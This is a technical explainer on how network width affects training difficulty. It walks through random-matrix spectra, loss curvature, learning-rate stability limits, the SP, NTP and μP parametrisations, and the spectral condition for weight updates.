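# Are wider neural networks harder to optimise? Hidden dimension, eigenvalue growth and training difficulty

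## What it means for a network to be wide, and for training to be hard

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, using adjustable numbers called parameters. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix (a rectangular grid of parameters) and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry in the result. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The network's width, n, is the number of units in a hidden layer, or equivalently the length of the list that layer produces. A matrix between two hidden layers of width n has n² entries, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The other usual way to enlarge a network is to add layers, which increases its depth.

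Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps meant to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. Researchers disagree about how width affects this process, though they are often measuring different things. Some argue that wide networks are harder to optimise, because their weight matrices have larger eigenvalues and only small steps keep training stable. A large body of theory and experiment suggests the opposite.

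### How wide current models are

Language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. A transformer's width is the length of this vector, written d or d_model. Each layer has a feed-forward part, a small multilayer perceptron that expands the vector to an inner size, usually a few times d, and then shrinks it back. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used an inner size of 4d. "Hidden dimension" normally means d, not the inner size.

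The widths below come from the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (both 2026), and Moonshot's summaries of its models Kimi K2 (released 2025) and Kimi K3 (released July 2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Layers | Hidden dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1.1 billion | 28 | 1,536 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 9 billion | 36 | 4,096 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 35 billion | 64 | 5,120 |
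| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 43 | 4,096 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 379 billion | 61 | 6,144 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 40 | 5,120 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 61 | 7,168 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 7,168 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 |

Width has grown far more slowly than size. Kimi K3 has about 2,600 times as many parameters as the smallest K2-Horizon model but less than five times the width. It is no wider than Kimi K2, which has about a third as many parameters. Most of the growth went into extra layers and experts. The models from 284 billion parameters upwards are mixtures of experts, which split the feed-forward part into many parallel networks and send each token through only a few of them. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, a quantity proportional to width would therefore rise by a factor of 4.7, and one proportional to the square root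 of width would only about double.

### Eigenvalues, singular values and curvature

Multiplying a vector by a square matrix usually changes its length and direction. Along a few special directions, it only scales the vector, sometimes flipping its sign, and the scaling factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Any matrix, square or not, also has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and the factors by which it stretches them are its singular values. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) defines as the largest factor by which the matrix can increase the length of a vector.

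A matrix's eigenvalues and singular values can be very different. The two-by-two matrix with 10 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere has only zero eigenvalues, yet it stretches the vector (0, 1) to ten times its length, so its spectral norm is 10. A feed-forward matrix that turns d numbers into 4d numbers has no eigenvalues, because its output has a different dimension from its input. When people say that the eigenvalues of the weights grow, the claim that matters for training is nearly always about singular values.

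A separate set of eigenvalues describes the curvature of the loss. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the parameters move. For a network with a billion parameters, it has a billion rows. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and the largest, the curvature in the steepest-curving direction, is called the sharpness.

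Weights affect the sharpness of the loss, as a toy network with one weight per layer shows. If the first weight is a and the second is b, an input of 1 gives the output ab. The loss is ½(ab − y)², where y is the target, and its second derivative with respect to a is b². If b triples, the curvature in a increases ninefold, because the second weight magnifies any change in the first. Width also alters many other things in a real network, so this example only makes a link between large weights and a sharp loss plausible.

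### Why curvature limits the learning rate

Gradient descent updates the parameters by subtracting the gradient multiplied by a number η, the learning rate. Suppose that there is a single parameter x and that the loss is ½λx², a parabola with curvature λ and its minimum at zero. The gradient is λx, so one step takes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ. Above 2/λ, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, and training diverges.

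With λ = 20, the limit on the learning rate is 0.1. Starting from x = 1, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies x by −0.8 at each step, so x goes 1, −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 and converges to zero. A learning rate of 0.11 multiplies x by −1.2, so x goes 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and is above 9,000 after fifty steps. At 0.05, which is 1/λ, the factor is zero and x reaches the minimum in one step. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) notes that 1/λ is a popular choice of learning rate because it maximises the decrease in loss that classical theory guarantees.

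With more parameters, a quadratic loss splits into independent one-parameter problems, one for each eigenvalue of the Hessian. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of η = 0.11, the flat direction converges but the sharp one diverges, so the whole run diverges. At η = 0.09 both converge, but the error takes 21 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value in the sharp direction and 49 in the flat one. The sharpest direction therefore limits the learning rate, and training takes as long as the flattest direction needs to converge at that rate.

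A small learning rate therefore does not by itself make training slow. If we multiply both curvatures by ten, to 200 and 10, and cut the learning rate from 0.09 to 0.009, the factors 1 − ηλ stay the same, and so does the number of steps. Training slows down when the sharpest curvature grows relative to the others.

The 2/λ rule is exact only for plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss. Polyak momentum, the common form, adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, which raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/λ, or 3.8/λ when β is 0.9. Real losses are also not quadratic. Cohen and colleagues found that networks that cross the limit during training usually keep learning, with the sharpness hovering around 2/η. They named this regime the edge of stability.

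Large language models are mostly trained with other optimisers, of which Adam is the best known. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average v of the gradient and a running average u of the squared gradient, then subtracts η·v/(√u + ε) from the parameter, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √u cancels the scale of the gradient, so the size of a step depends on the learning rate and hardly on how steep the loss is. The relevant curvature for Adam is therefore a version of sharpness that accounts for the rescaling of each parameter, rather than ordinary sharpness. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, leave such optimisers out of their experiments for this reason.

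### The worry as a chain of claims

The case that width makes training harder has four links:

1. Wider networks have weight matrices with larger eigenvalues.
2. Larger weight eigenvalues make the loss sharper.
3. A sharper loss lowers the largest stable learning rate.
4. A smaller learning rate makes training harder.

The worry that wider networks are harder to train has a basis in both mathematics and experience. If the entries of a random matrix are independent Gaussian numbers of a fixed typical size, its norm grows as the square root of its width. Practitioners who train large models also find that trouble with norms tends to get worse with scale.

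This worry dates back to at least 2019, when *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* gave a stability limit proportional to 1/width for networks set up in the standard way. A recent version concerns changes to the weights more than the weights themselves. According to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), a small change to the weights during training shifts the prediction scores much further in a wide model than in a narrow one. Its remedy is one line of code that divides the scores by the width, after which the same learning rates work at different widths.

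Each link in this argument needs its own evidence. The step from sharpness to learning rate is simple arithmetic for a quadratic loss but less certain for a real network's loss. The claim about weight eigenvalues depends on the size of the initial weights, which doesn't have to stay fixed as the network widens. The last link, from a smaller learning rate to harder training, looks weakest, because multiplying every curvature by ten changed only the learning rate.

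### Four senses of "harder"

"Harder" could mean that the stability limit, the largest learning rate at which training does not diverge, falls as the network widens. The chain above uses the word in this sense. The limit is easy to measure, but whether it falls with width depends on how the network is parameterised. The 2019 study that found a limit proportional to 1/width also found that the limit stays constant under a different scaling of the weights.

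It could also mean that training is more sensitive to the learning rate. To measure this learning-rate sensitivity, Wortsman and colleagues train the same model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They take the final loss of each run (or the loss at initialisation, if that is lower), subtract the best loss, and average the differences. If a model starts at a loss of 10.4, reaches 3.0 at four of the rates and fails completely at the other three, its sensitivity is 3 × 7.4 / 7, or about 3.2. A high value means that a badly chosen rate raises the loss a lot. Wortsman and colleagues point out that high sensitivity need not matter much in practice if the best rate stays the same across model sizes, because a small model that takes little compute to train is then enough to find it.

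For anyone paying for the computation, a more natural measure of training difficulty is the number of steps a network needs to reach a given loss at its own best learning rate. A wide network might have a lower stability limit than a narrow one and still reach that loss in fewer steps.

Finally, training can be hard in the sense that runs often fail. Teams that train large transformers have reported instabilities that did not appear at smaller scales with the same settings, and this is probably what most engineers mean when they call big models hard to train. But big models differ from small ones in more than width. For example, the *DeepSeek-V4* report describes repeated spikes in the loss, traces them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and suggests that the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts makes these values worse.

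### Three ways to scale a network with its width

A parametrisation is a rule for how a network's other settings change as the network is widened. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a choice, for each layer, of how the variance of the initial weights, a fixed multiplier on the layer's output, and the learning rate change with n. Three parametrisations often come up in work on width: the standard parametrisation (SP), the neural tangent parametrisation (NTP) and the maximal update parametrisation (μP).

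The table follows *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) and applies to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a random batch of data at each step. It leaves out constants, so an entry of 1 means the quantity does not change with width.

| Parametrisation | Layer | Initial variance | Multiplier | Learning rate (SGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | input | 1 | 1 | one rate for all layers |
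| SP | hidden | 1/n | 1 | one rate for all layers |
| SP | output | 1/n | 1 | one rate for all layers |
| NTP | input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NTP | hidden | 1 | 1/√n | 1 |
| NTP | output | 1 | 1/√n | 1 |
| μP | input | 1/n | √n | 1 |
| μP | hidden | 1/n | 1 | 1 |
| μP | output | 1/n | 1/√n | 1 |

SP and NTP describe the same network before training, because weights of variance 1 with a multiplier of 1/√n act exactly like weights of variance 1/n with no multiplier. They differ from the first update onward, because the multiplier scales the gradient as well as the output. A step of gradient descent changes the effective weight by its gradient times a factor of η times the multiplier squared. In the hidden and output layers of NTP, this factor is η/n, so the constant learning rate in the table is equivalent to an SP learning rate that shrinks as 1/n in those layers.

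Because these steps are so small, the hidden layers of a very wide network barely learn. According to *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023), the values that enter the hidden units change by an amount of order 1/√n under NTP, and a very wide network behaves like a kernel method, which is effectively a linear model built on features fixed by the random initial weights. μP keeps this change the same size at every width. SP has a different problem, because it uses a single learning rate for all layers. Everett and colleagues calculate that, under common assumptions, the hidden layers of an SP network trained with SGD need a rate proportional to 1/√n, while the output layer needs one proportional to 1/n. At the larger rate the output grows without bound as the network widens, and at the smaller rate the updates to the earlier layers shrink towards zero.

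The entries in the last column change with Adam, since the size of the gradient no longer matters. If the multipliers are all 1, the hidden layers need a learning rate proportional to 1/n under μP. The learning rate can therefore fall as width grows even under μP, which engineers adopt to make wide networks easy to tune.

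## The eigenvalues of a weight matrix before training

Before training, a weight matrix holds random numbers, so random matrix theory predicts its eigenvalues and singular values without any data. One example is an n-by-n matrix whose entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

### Eigenvalues fill a disc

Most eigenvalues of such a matrix are complex numbers, so the matrix rotates vectors as well as scaling them. The absolute value of each eigenvalue is the scaling factor. According to the circular law, the eigenvalues of a large matrix spread evenly over a disc of radius σ√n centred on zero in the complex plane. Mehta first proved this for Gaussian entries, and Tao and Vu later extended the proof to entries with finite variance (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2010, *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*). If the entries also have a finite fourth moment, as Gaussian ones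 do, the largest eigenvalue lies close to the edge of the disc.

The singular values follow a different rule, the Marchenko-Pastur law. For an m-by-n matrix, nearly all of them lie between σ|√m − √n| and σ(√m + √n). The spectral norm is close to the upper end, which for a square matrix is 2σ√n, twice the radius of the disc. This estimate is accurate at ordinary widths. For Gaussian entries, the chance that the norm exceeds σ(√m + √n) by more than 4σ is below one in a thousand, according to a bound in Rudelson and Vershynin's survey. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) notes that the weights of randomly initialised networks match the law and that trained weights depart from it.

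The matrix stretches a typical vector by less than the spectral norm. When it multiplies a vector x of length 1, each output is a sum of n products, one per entry of x. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum with variance σ². With m outputs, the squared length of the result is about mσ², so its length is about σ√m. For a square matrix that is σ√n, half the spectral norm of 2σ√n. Only a vector that lines up with the top singular direction is stretched by the full 2σ√n, and a vector chosen independently of the matrix almost never lines up with it.

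### One pass or many

Eigenvalues matter when a network applies the same matrix repeatedly, as a recurrent network does when it multiplies its hidden state by one weight matrix at every time step. In a multilayer perceptron, or a transformer with separate weights for each layer, the signal passes through each matrix only once, so singular values matter instead. The eigenvalues of one layer don't compound with those of the next because each layer's matrix has its own eigenvectors.

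The spectral norm and the eigenvalues can give very different estimates of how much repeated multiplication by a matrix stretches a vector. Tao (2010), in *Outliers in the spectrum of iid matrices with bounded rank perturbations*, gives the norm of the m-th power of a wide random matrix with σ = 1/√n as m + 1. One application can therefore stretch a vector by a factor of 2, and a hundred applications by at most about 101. Multiplying the spectral norms would give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The eigenvalues, which have absolute value at most about 1, are a much better guide to growth over many applications.

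If σ stays at 0.02 instead, the disc has radius 0.64 at n = 1,024 and 2.56 at n = 16,384. Ignoring the nonlinearity, a recurrent network would shrink its state by a factor of about 10¹⁹ over a hundred steps at the smaller width and magnify it by about 10⁴¹ at the larger, so increasing the width at a fixed σ eventually makes the network unstable.

### Choosing the entry size

The effect is milder in a single layer. With σ fixed at 0.02, the spectral norm of a square matrix is about 1.3 at n = 1,024 and 5.1 at n = 16,384. With σ = 1/√n, it is about 2 at both widths. The square-root growth behind the worry about wide networks therefore occurs when σ is fixed and disappears when σ shrinks as 1/√n.

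Researchers have set weights this way for decades, mainly to make deep networks trainable. *Fan-in* is the number of inputs to a unit, and *fan-out* is the number of units that a layer feeds. According to *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021), LeCun and colleagues proposed a variance of 1/fan-in in 1998, and Glorot and Bengio proposed 2/(fan-in + fan-out) in 2010. Both equal 1/n for an n × n matrix. Glorot and Bengio's rule also keeps the spectral norm of an m × n matrix of any shape at or below about 2, because (√m + √n)² ≤ 2(m + n).

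He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, adapted the rule to the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the values entering one layer's ReLUs have variance V and are symmetric around zero, the ReLUs set half of them to zero, so the mean square of the outputs is V/2. The next layer sums n of these outputs, each multiplied by a weight of variance σ², which gives a variance of nσ²V/2. Keeping the variance the same from layer to layer therefore requires σ² = 2/n.

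Depth makes this condition strict, because a factor of β per layer becomes β^L after L layers. Kaiming He and colleagues work through an image network whose layers had 64 to 512 filters and whose weights all started with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.059 for the narrowest layers and 0.021 for the widest, so 0.01 was too small for every layer, especially the narrowest. As a result, the gradient reaching the second layer from the tenth was about 17,000 times smaller than it would have been under their formula. A 30-layer network trained successfully with their rule but stalled with Glorot and Bengio's, which leaves out the factor of 2.

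Some language models draw their initial weights with a fixed standard deviation, and others use one that shrinks with width. GPT-2's recipe, which *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reproduces, uses 0.02 and scales down the weights that write to the residual stream according to depth. *OLMoE* (2024) describes 0.02 as common for dense models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) calls √(2/(5d)) widely adopted, and *ArchSpace* (2026) uses it for its baselines. This is Glorot and Bengio's formula for a matrix that turns d numbers into 4d, and it gives 0.02 at a width of 1,000. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) uses 0.5/√d, which gives 0.016, 0.011 and 0.009 for its three models, whose widths are 1,024, 2,048 and 3,072.

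| Standard deviation of entries | Value at n = 1,024 | Value at n = 16,384 | Spectral norm at n = 1,024 | Spectral norm at n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 1/√n | 0.031 | 0.008 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| √(2/n) | 0.044 | 0.011 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| √(2/(5n)) | 0.020 | 0.005 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5/√n | 0.016 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The norms are for square matrices.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a change in the opposite direction, from a 1/√d scheme to 0.02 for every parameter. In a test designed to provoke instability, the new scheme had no loss spikes, and a score for spikes in the gradient fell from 0.40 to 0.03, though the loss came down slightly more slowly. This is some evidence that a fixed entry size isn't harmful. But the old scheme also shrank the weights in later layers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of width. A fixed 0.02 also departs only modestly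 from the 1/√d scheme at the widths in use today. Across the models tabulated earlier, the spectral norm rises from 1.6 at a width of 1,536 to 3.4 at a width of 7,168.

### The smallest singular value

Width also affects the smallest singular value, and no choice of σ removes this effect. The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A matrix with a high condition number stretches some directions far more than others, and it distorts gradients passing back through it in the same way.

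For a square Gaussian matrix with σ = 1/√n, the largest singular value is about 2 and the smallest is of order 1/n, so their ratio, the condition number, grows in proportion to n. Von Neumann and Goldstine predicted this from heuristics and experiments, and Edelman and Szarek later proved it for Gaussian matrices. Edelman's formula for the smallest singular value, which Rudelson and Vershynin quote, implies a median condition number of about 3.7n, or about 3,800 at n = 1,024 and 60,000 at n = 16,384. Changing σ multiplies every singular value by the same number, so it does not change the condition number.

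These figures are less serious than they seem, because the share of directions that the matrix nearly erases doesn't grow with width. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, about 6% of the singular values of a square matrix with σ = 1/√n are below 0.1 at any width. A wider matrix has more singular values, so the smallest is closer to zero, but a typical vector still keeps its length.

The condition number also depends on the matrix's shape. A matrix that turns n numbers into 4n, with σ = 1/√n, has singular values between about 1 and 3, so its condition number is about 3 at every width. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) describes tall random matrices as approximate isometries, maps that nearly preserve length up to an overall scale. The first matrix in a transformer's feed-forward part has this shape. The second matrix turns the 4n numbers back into n, and the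 condition number of the pair grows with width again because together they act as a square matrix.

### Orthogonal weights, residual connections and normalisation

Orthogonal initialisation removes the spread in singular values by starting each square layer as a random rotation or reflection. Every singular value is then 1, so the condition number is 1 at any width. Products of orthogonal matrices are also orthogonal, whereas products of Gaussian matrices become worse conditioned with depth. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) gives the largest squared singular value of a product of L wide Gaussian matrices as (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L. The largest singular value therefore grows from 2 for one layer to 5.3 for ten, regardless of width.

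In deep networks without nonlinearities, orthogonal weights make the training time independent of depth. In ordinary networks, the benefit depends on the nonlinearity. Pennington and colleagues show that ReLU networks cannot keep all their singular values near 1 even with orthogonal weights, because the ReLU switches off about half the units. Networks with the S-shaped tanh function can come close, and in image classification tests of 200-layer networks, those that came closest learned fastest.

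A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + f(x). If f acts as a matrix with spectral norm δ < 1, the singular values of the whole layer lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. At δ = 0.1, the condition number is at most about 1.22, even if the matrix inside f is close to singular. This protection requires a small δ, which again depends on the size of the matrix's entries.

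Normalisation layers, which transformers use throughout, rescale each vector to a standard size. If every weight in a matrix doubles, a normalisation layer placed after it cancels the change. This may be part of the reason a fixed 0.02 works in OLMo 2, which normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward block. But normalisation barely changes the condition number. *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) shows that in a wide network, a normalisation layer approximately divides all small changes to its input by σₓ, the standard deviation of the input's entries. Because the divisor is the same in every direction, the ratios between directions stay nearly the same.

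That division can itself bring back a dependence on width. Takase and colleagues bound how much a feed-forward block with normalised input and a residual connection can magnify a small change. Ignoring the nonlinearity, the bound is

1 + (σ₁σ₂/σₓ)(√d + √d_ff)²,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the entry sizes of the block's two matrices and d_ff is its inner size. Take d_ff = 4d and 50 layers, with σ₁ = √(2/(5d)) and σ₂ ten times smaller to allow for depth. The second term is then 0.36/σₓ. If σₓ is 1, width drops out. But if the vectors that represent the tokens at the input also start with entries of size √(2/(5d)), the term for the first block is about 18 at a width of 1,024 and 73 at 16,384. Multiplying those vectors by √d, as the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* does, removes the growth. These are upper limits, and the actual magnification may be much lower.

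### Structure grows faster than noise

These estimates all assume independent entries with mean zero. If we add the same small number c to every entry, multiplying the matrix by a vector of ones gives outputs of about cn, because the n copies of c add up while the random parts mostly cancel and contribute only about σ√n. The vector of ones is therefore close to an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue near cn. Tao proves that for a wide matrix with a fixed c, exactly one eigenvalue lies outside the disc, near cn, and the rest remain inside it.

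With σ = 0.02 and c = 0.002, the common component is a tenth the size of the noise and hard to spot in any single entry. At n = 1,024, it produces an eigenvalue of about 2, while the disc has a radius of 0.64. At n = 16,384, the eigenvalue is about 33 and the radius is 2.56. Fan-in scaling only partly prevents this growth, because if σ and c both shrink as 1/√n, the disc stays the same size but the outlier still grows as √n. For the outlier to stay constant, c has to shrink as 1/n.

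The shared component can also vary between entries. Suppose each unit i has a sign sᵢ of +1 or −1, and the entry in row i and column j contains c·sᵢ·sⱼ. The matrix again has an eigenvalue near cn, even though its entries may average zero. Random initialisation produces almost no shared component. The entries of a fresh matrix average about σ/n, which would contribute an eigenvalue of only about σ, far inside the disc. Training introduces a shared component because gradient updates are low-rank, meaning they change the whole matrix along a few shared patterns.

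## How one training step changes the eigenvalues as width grows

A training step adds an update to each weight matrix. Suppose a layer with weight matrix W takes an input x and computes h = Wx. For one training example, let g be the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of h. The weight in row i and column j multiplies xⱼ and adds the result to hᵢ, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is gᵢxⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is the grid of these products, called the outer product of g and x and written gxᵀ.

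If x = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1), the gradient has rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2), both multiples of x, so it has rank one. When the gradient multiplies a vector, the part of that vector perpendicular to x has no effect on the output, which is always a multiple of g.

A step of gradient descent adds −ηgxᵀ to a layer's weights, where x is the layer's input. We use ‖·‖ for the length of a vector and the spectral norm of a matrix. The update has a single nonzero singular value, η‖g‖‖x‖, which is therefore its spectral norm. It stretches vectors along x the most, so it is perfectly aligned with the input that produced it, whereas a random weight matrix has no special relationship to its input.

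### Why the update grows with width

Without its running averages, Adam would move every weight by η, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The sign of gᵢxⱼ is the sign of gᵢ times the sign of xⱼ, so for one example this update is also an outer product, η times the product of two vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. Each vector has length √n in a square layer, so the update's spectral norm is η × √n × √n = ηn. If the signs were random and independent, the formula for random matrices would give about 2η√n.

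The table uses η = 0.001 and initial weights with standard deviation 1/√n.

| Square matrix | Spectral norm at n = 1,024 | Spectral norm at n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one update with entries ±η | 1.02 | 16.4 |
| Unstructured update with entries ±η | 0.064 | 0.26 |
| Initial weights | 2 | 2 |

At the larger width, a typical initial weight is 0.0078, so the step changes it by about an eighth. But if the update has rank one, its norm is eight times that of the initial weights, because the small changes all act in the same direction when the layer receives x. Taking signs weakens this alignment only slightly. If the entries of x are Gaussian, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with x.

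The eigenvalues barely change in this step. A rank-one matrix has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, and here it is −η times the dot product of the two sign vectors. If the two vectors are unrelated, their dot product is typically about √n in size, so the eigenvalue is about 0.13 in size at n = 16,384. That is too small to lie outside the disc of radius 1 that the eigenvalues of the initial matrix fill. But the spectral norm rises from 2 to between 14 and 19. In practice, training usually starts with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, so a run with a peak rate of 0.001 would not take this full step at the start.

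### The spectral condition

Yang and colleagues derive how large an update should be from two requirements on each hidden layer. The typical size of an entry in the layer's output h should not depend on the width, and neither should the typical change in that entry after a step. If either grew with width, wide networks would become unstable, and if the change shrank, their hidden layers would stop learning. A vector of n entries of typical size 1 has length √n, so h and its change Δh should both have lengths of order √fan-out, given an input x whose length is of order √fan-in.

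The initial weights must turn a vector of length √fan-in into one of length √fan-out, stretching it by a factor of √(fan-out/fan-in). If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, a random matrix stretches a typical vector by a fixed fraction of the matrix's spectral norm. The spectral norm of W should therefore be of order √(fan-out/fan-in).

After a step, the weights are W + ΔW. The input is now x + Δx, because the earlier layers have changed too. Subtracting the old output from the new one gives

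Δh = ΔW x + W Δx + ΔW Δx.

A matrix can't stretch a vector by more than its spectral norm. So if ‖ΔW‖ is also of order √(fan-out/fan-in), and Δx is no longer than order √fan-in, then each term of Δh has a length of at most order √fan-out, which keeps Δh from being too large. Δh isn't too small either, because alignment gives ΔW x a length of exactly ‖ΔW‖‖x‖, and the other terms are unlikely to cancel it. The same argument then applies to the next layer, whose input is this layer's output.

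The spectral condition is therefore that

‖W‖ and ‖ΔW‖ are both of order √(fan-out/fan-in).

For a square hidden matrix, the right-hand side is 1, so neither norm should change with width. Yang and colleagues also prove that if either norm exceeds this scaling, training blows up as the width increases.

### From the condition to learning rates

A rank-one Adam update with entries of size η has norm η√(fan-in × fan-out). Setting this norm equal to √(fan-out/fan-in) gives the μP learning rate for Adam, η = 1/fan-in up to a constant. For a hidden matrix, this is 1/n. A rate of 0.001 at width 1,024 becomes 0.0000625 at width 16,384, and the update's norm is 1.02 at both widths.

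In SGD, the size of the update depends on the size of the gradient, so the learning rate must account for both. An update of the right size should change the loss by an amount of order 1. To a first approximation, the size of this change is the norm of the update times the norm of the gradient, since the two point in opposite directions and have rank one. If the update has norm √(fan-out/fan-in), the gradient must have norm √(fan-in/fan-out), and the learning rate is their ratio, fan-out/fan-in. This is constant for hidden layers, proportional to n for the input layer and proportional to 1/n for the output layer. Once the multipliers are folded into the weights, these are the μP rates for SGD tabulated earlier.

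μP first came from a much more involved theory that tracks the distribution of a network's features in the limit of infinite width. The spectral derivation reaches the same rule with ordinary linear algebra, and it also clears up the common claim that the weights of very wide networks hardly move. Under μP, initial entries have size 1/√n and update entries have size 1/n, so the relative change in a typical weight shrinks towards zero. The spectral norms of the weights and the update nevertheless stay comparable.

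Yang and colleagues tested this on multilayer perceptrons with widths from 16 to 4,096, trained for 10,000 steps to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 small images. Under μP, the relative change in a hidden matrix's spectral norm was roughly the same at every width. The relative change in its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, fell as width grew. The theory strictly applies only when the number of steps is small relative to the width, so the close match after thousands of steps surprised the researchers.

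### Where SP and NTP break the condition

SP and NTP start with the same weights, which satisfy the condition in square hidden layers but not in the output layer. If the output layer turns n numbers into k outputs, its spectral norm should be of order √(k/n). With entries of size 1/√n, the norm is about 1 + √(k/n), which is too large by a factor of 1 + √(n/k). This is harmless at first, because the hidden features are unrelated to the output weights. But training can align the two, and the outputs then grow with width.

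How much this matters depends on the number of outputs. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to explain why language models and image classifiers behave differently under SP. For a classifier with ten categories, the excess factor is about 11 at n = 1,024 and 41 at n = 16,384. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it is only 1.09 and 1.36 at the same widths. Most language models are too narrow relative to their vocabularies for this flaw to show.

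When k is fixed, the oversized output weights also make the gradient that reaches the hidden layers √n times larger than under μP. The table gives the resulting size of a hidden-layer update, without constants and with multipliers folded into the weights. The spectral condition requires the entry in the last column to be 1.

| Parametrisation | Optimiser | Hidden learning rate | Spectral norm of hidden update |
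|---|---|---|---|
| SP | SGD | 1 | √n |
| SP | Adam | 1 | n |
| NTP | SGD | 1/n | 1/√n |
| μP | SGD | 1 | 1 |
| μP | Adam | 1/n | 1 |

At a fixed learning rate, SP's updates grow with width until they dominate the initial weights, while NTP's shrink towards zero. In the experiment with aeroplanes and cars, the relative change in the hidden matrix under NTP fell as 1/√n. Eigenvalue growth is a reasonable concern for SP with Adam, because the norm of an update can grow in proportion to width. A smaller learning rate for the hidden layers removes that growth.

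### Batches and the rank of an update

Every entry in this table assumes that updates have low rank and stay aligned with the layer's input. This assumption holds exactly for a single example, but real training averages the gradient over a batch of B examples, so the update is a sum of B outer products.

The stable rank of a matrix is the square of the ratio of its Frobenius norm to its spectral norm. It is 1 for a rank-one matrix and about n/4 for a random n × n matrix. An n × n update with entries of size η has a Frobenius norm of ηn, so if its stable rank is r, its spectral norm is ηn/√r. This gives ηn when r is 1 and 2η√n when r is n/4, which are the two estimates in the first table.

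Yang and colleagues measured the stable rank in three-layer perceptrons of width 300 at the start of training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, even for large batches, and the updates remained well aligned with the inputs. A stable rank of 10 would cut the norm to about a third of ηn, but the norm would still grow in proportion to n as long as the stable rank didn't grow with width. The experiment used only one width, so it can't show whether the stable rank grows. The theory assumes that the batch size stays fixed as the network widens.

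### Measurements of alignment during training

Everett and colleagues measure how closely the update ΔW aligns with the input x. Each entry of ΔW x is a sum of n products, which grows as √n if the update and the input are unrelated and as n if they are aligned. In general it grows as n^α, with α between ½ and 1. With full alignment (α = 1), Adam's learning rate for hidden layers must fall as 1/n, which is the μP rule. With no alignment (α = ½), it only needs to fall as 1/√n.

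To see where real networks lie, they computed

A = log of [rms(Wx) / (rms(W) · rms(x))], to base fan-in,

where rms is the root mean square of the entries. A is 0.5 for random weights and 1 for full alignment. In transformers of width 4,096 trained with Adam, it began at 0.5 and then varied a lot during training. In the feed-forward layers it never exceeded 0.8. In the output layer it peaked above 0.9 under μP and then fell, while under SP and NTP it peaked between 0.7 and 0.8. Everett and colleagues concluded that the standard assumption of full alignment may be too cautious.

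Haas and colleagues object that this measure mixes the alignment of the updates with that of the random initial weights, because W includes both. This can hide even a perfectly aligned update. At width 4,096, suppose that the initial entries have size 1/64 and that a perfectly aligned rank-one update has entries of size 1/4,096. The initial weights and the update each contribute about 1 to a typical output, so the output has a root mean square of about √2. But rms(W) is still almost exactly 1/64, because the update's entries are so small. A is then 0.54, close to the value for pure noise. Values between 0.5 and 0.8 are therefore weak evidence against alignment.

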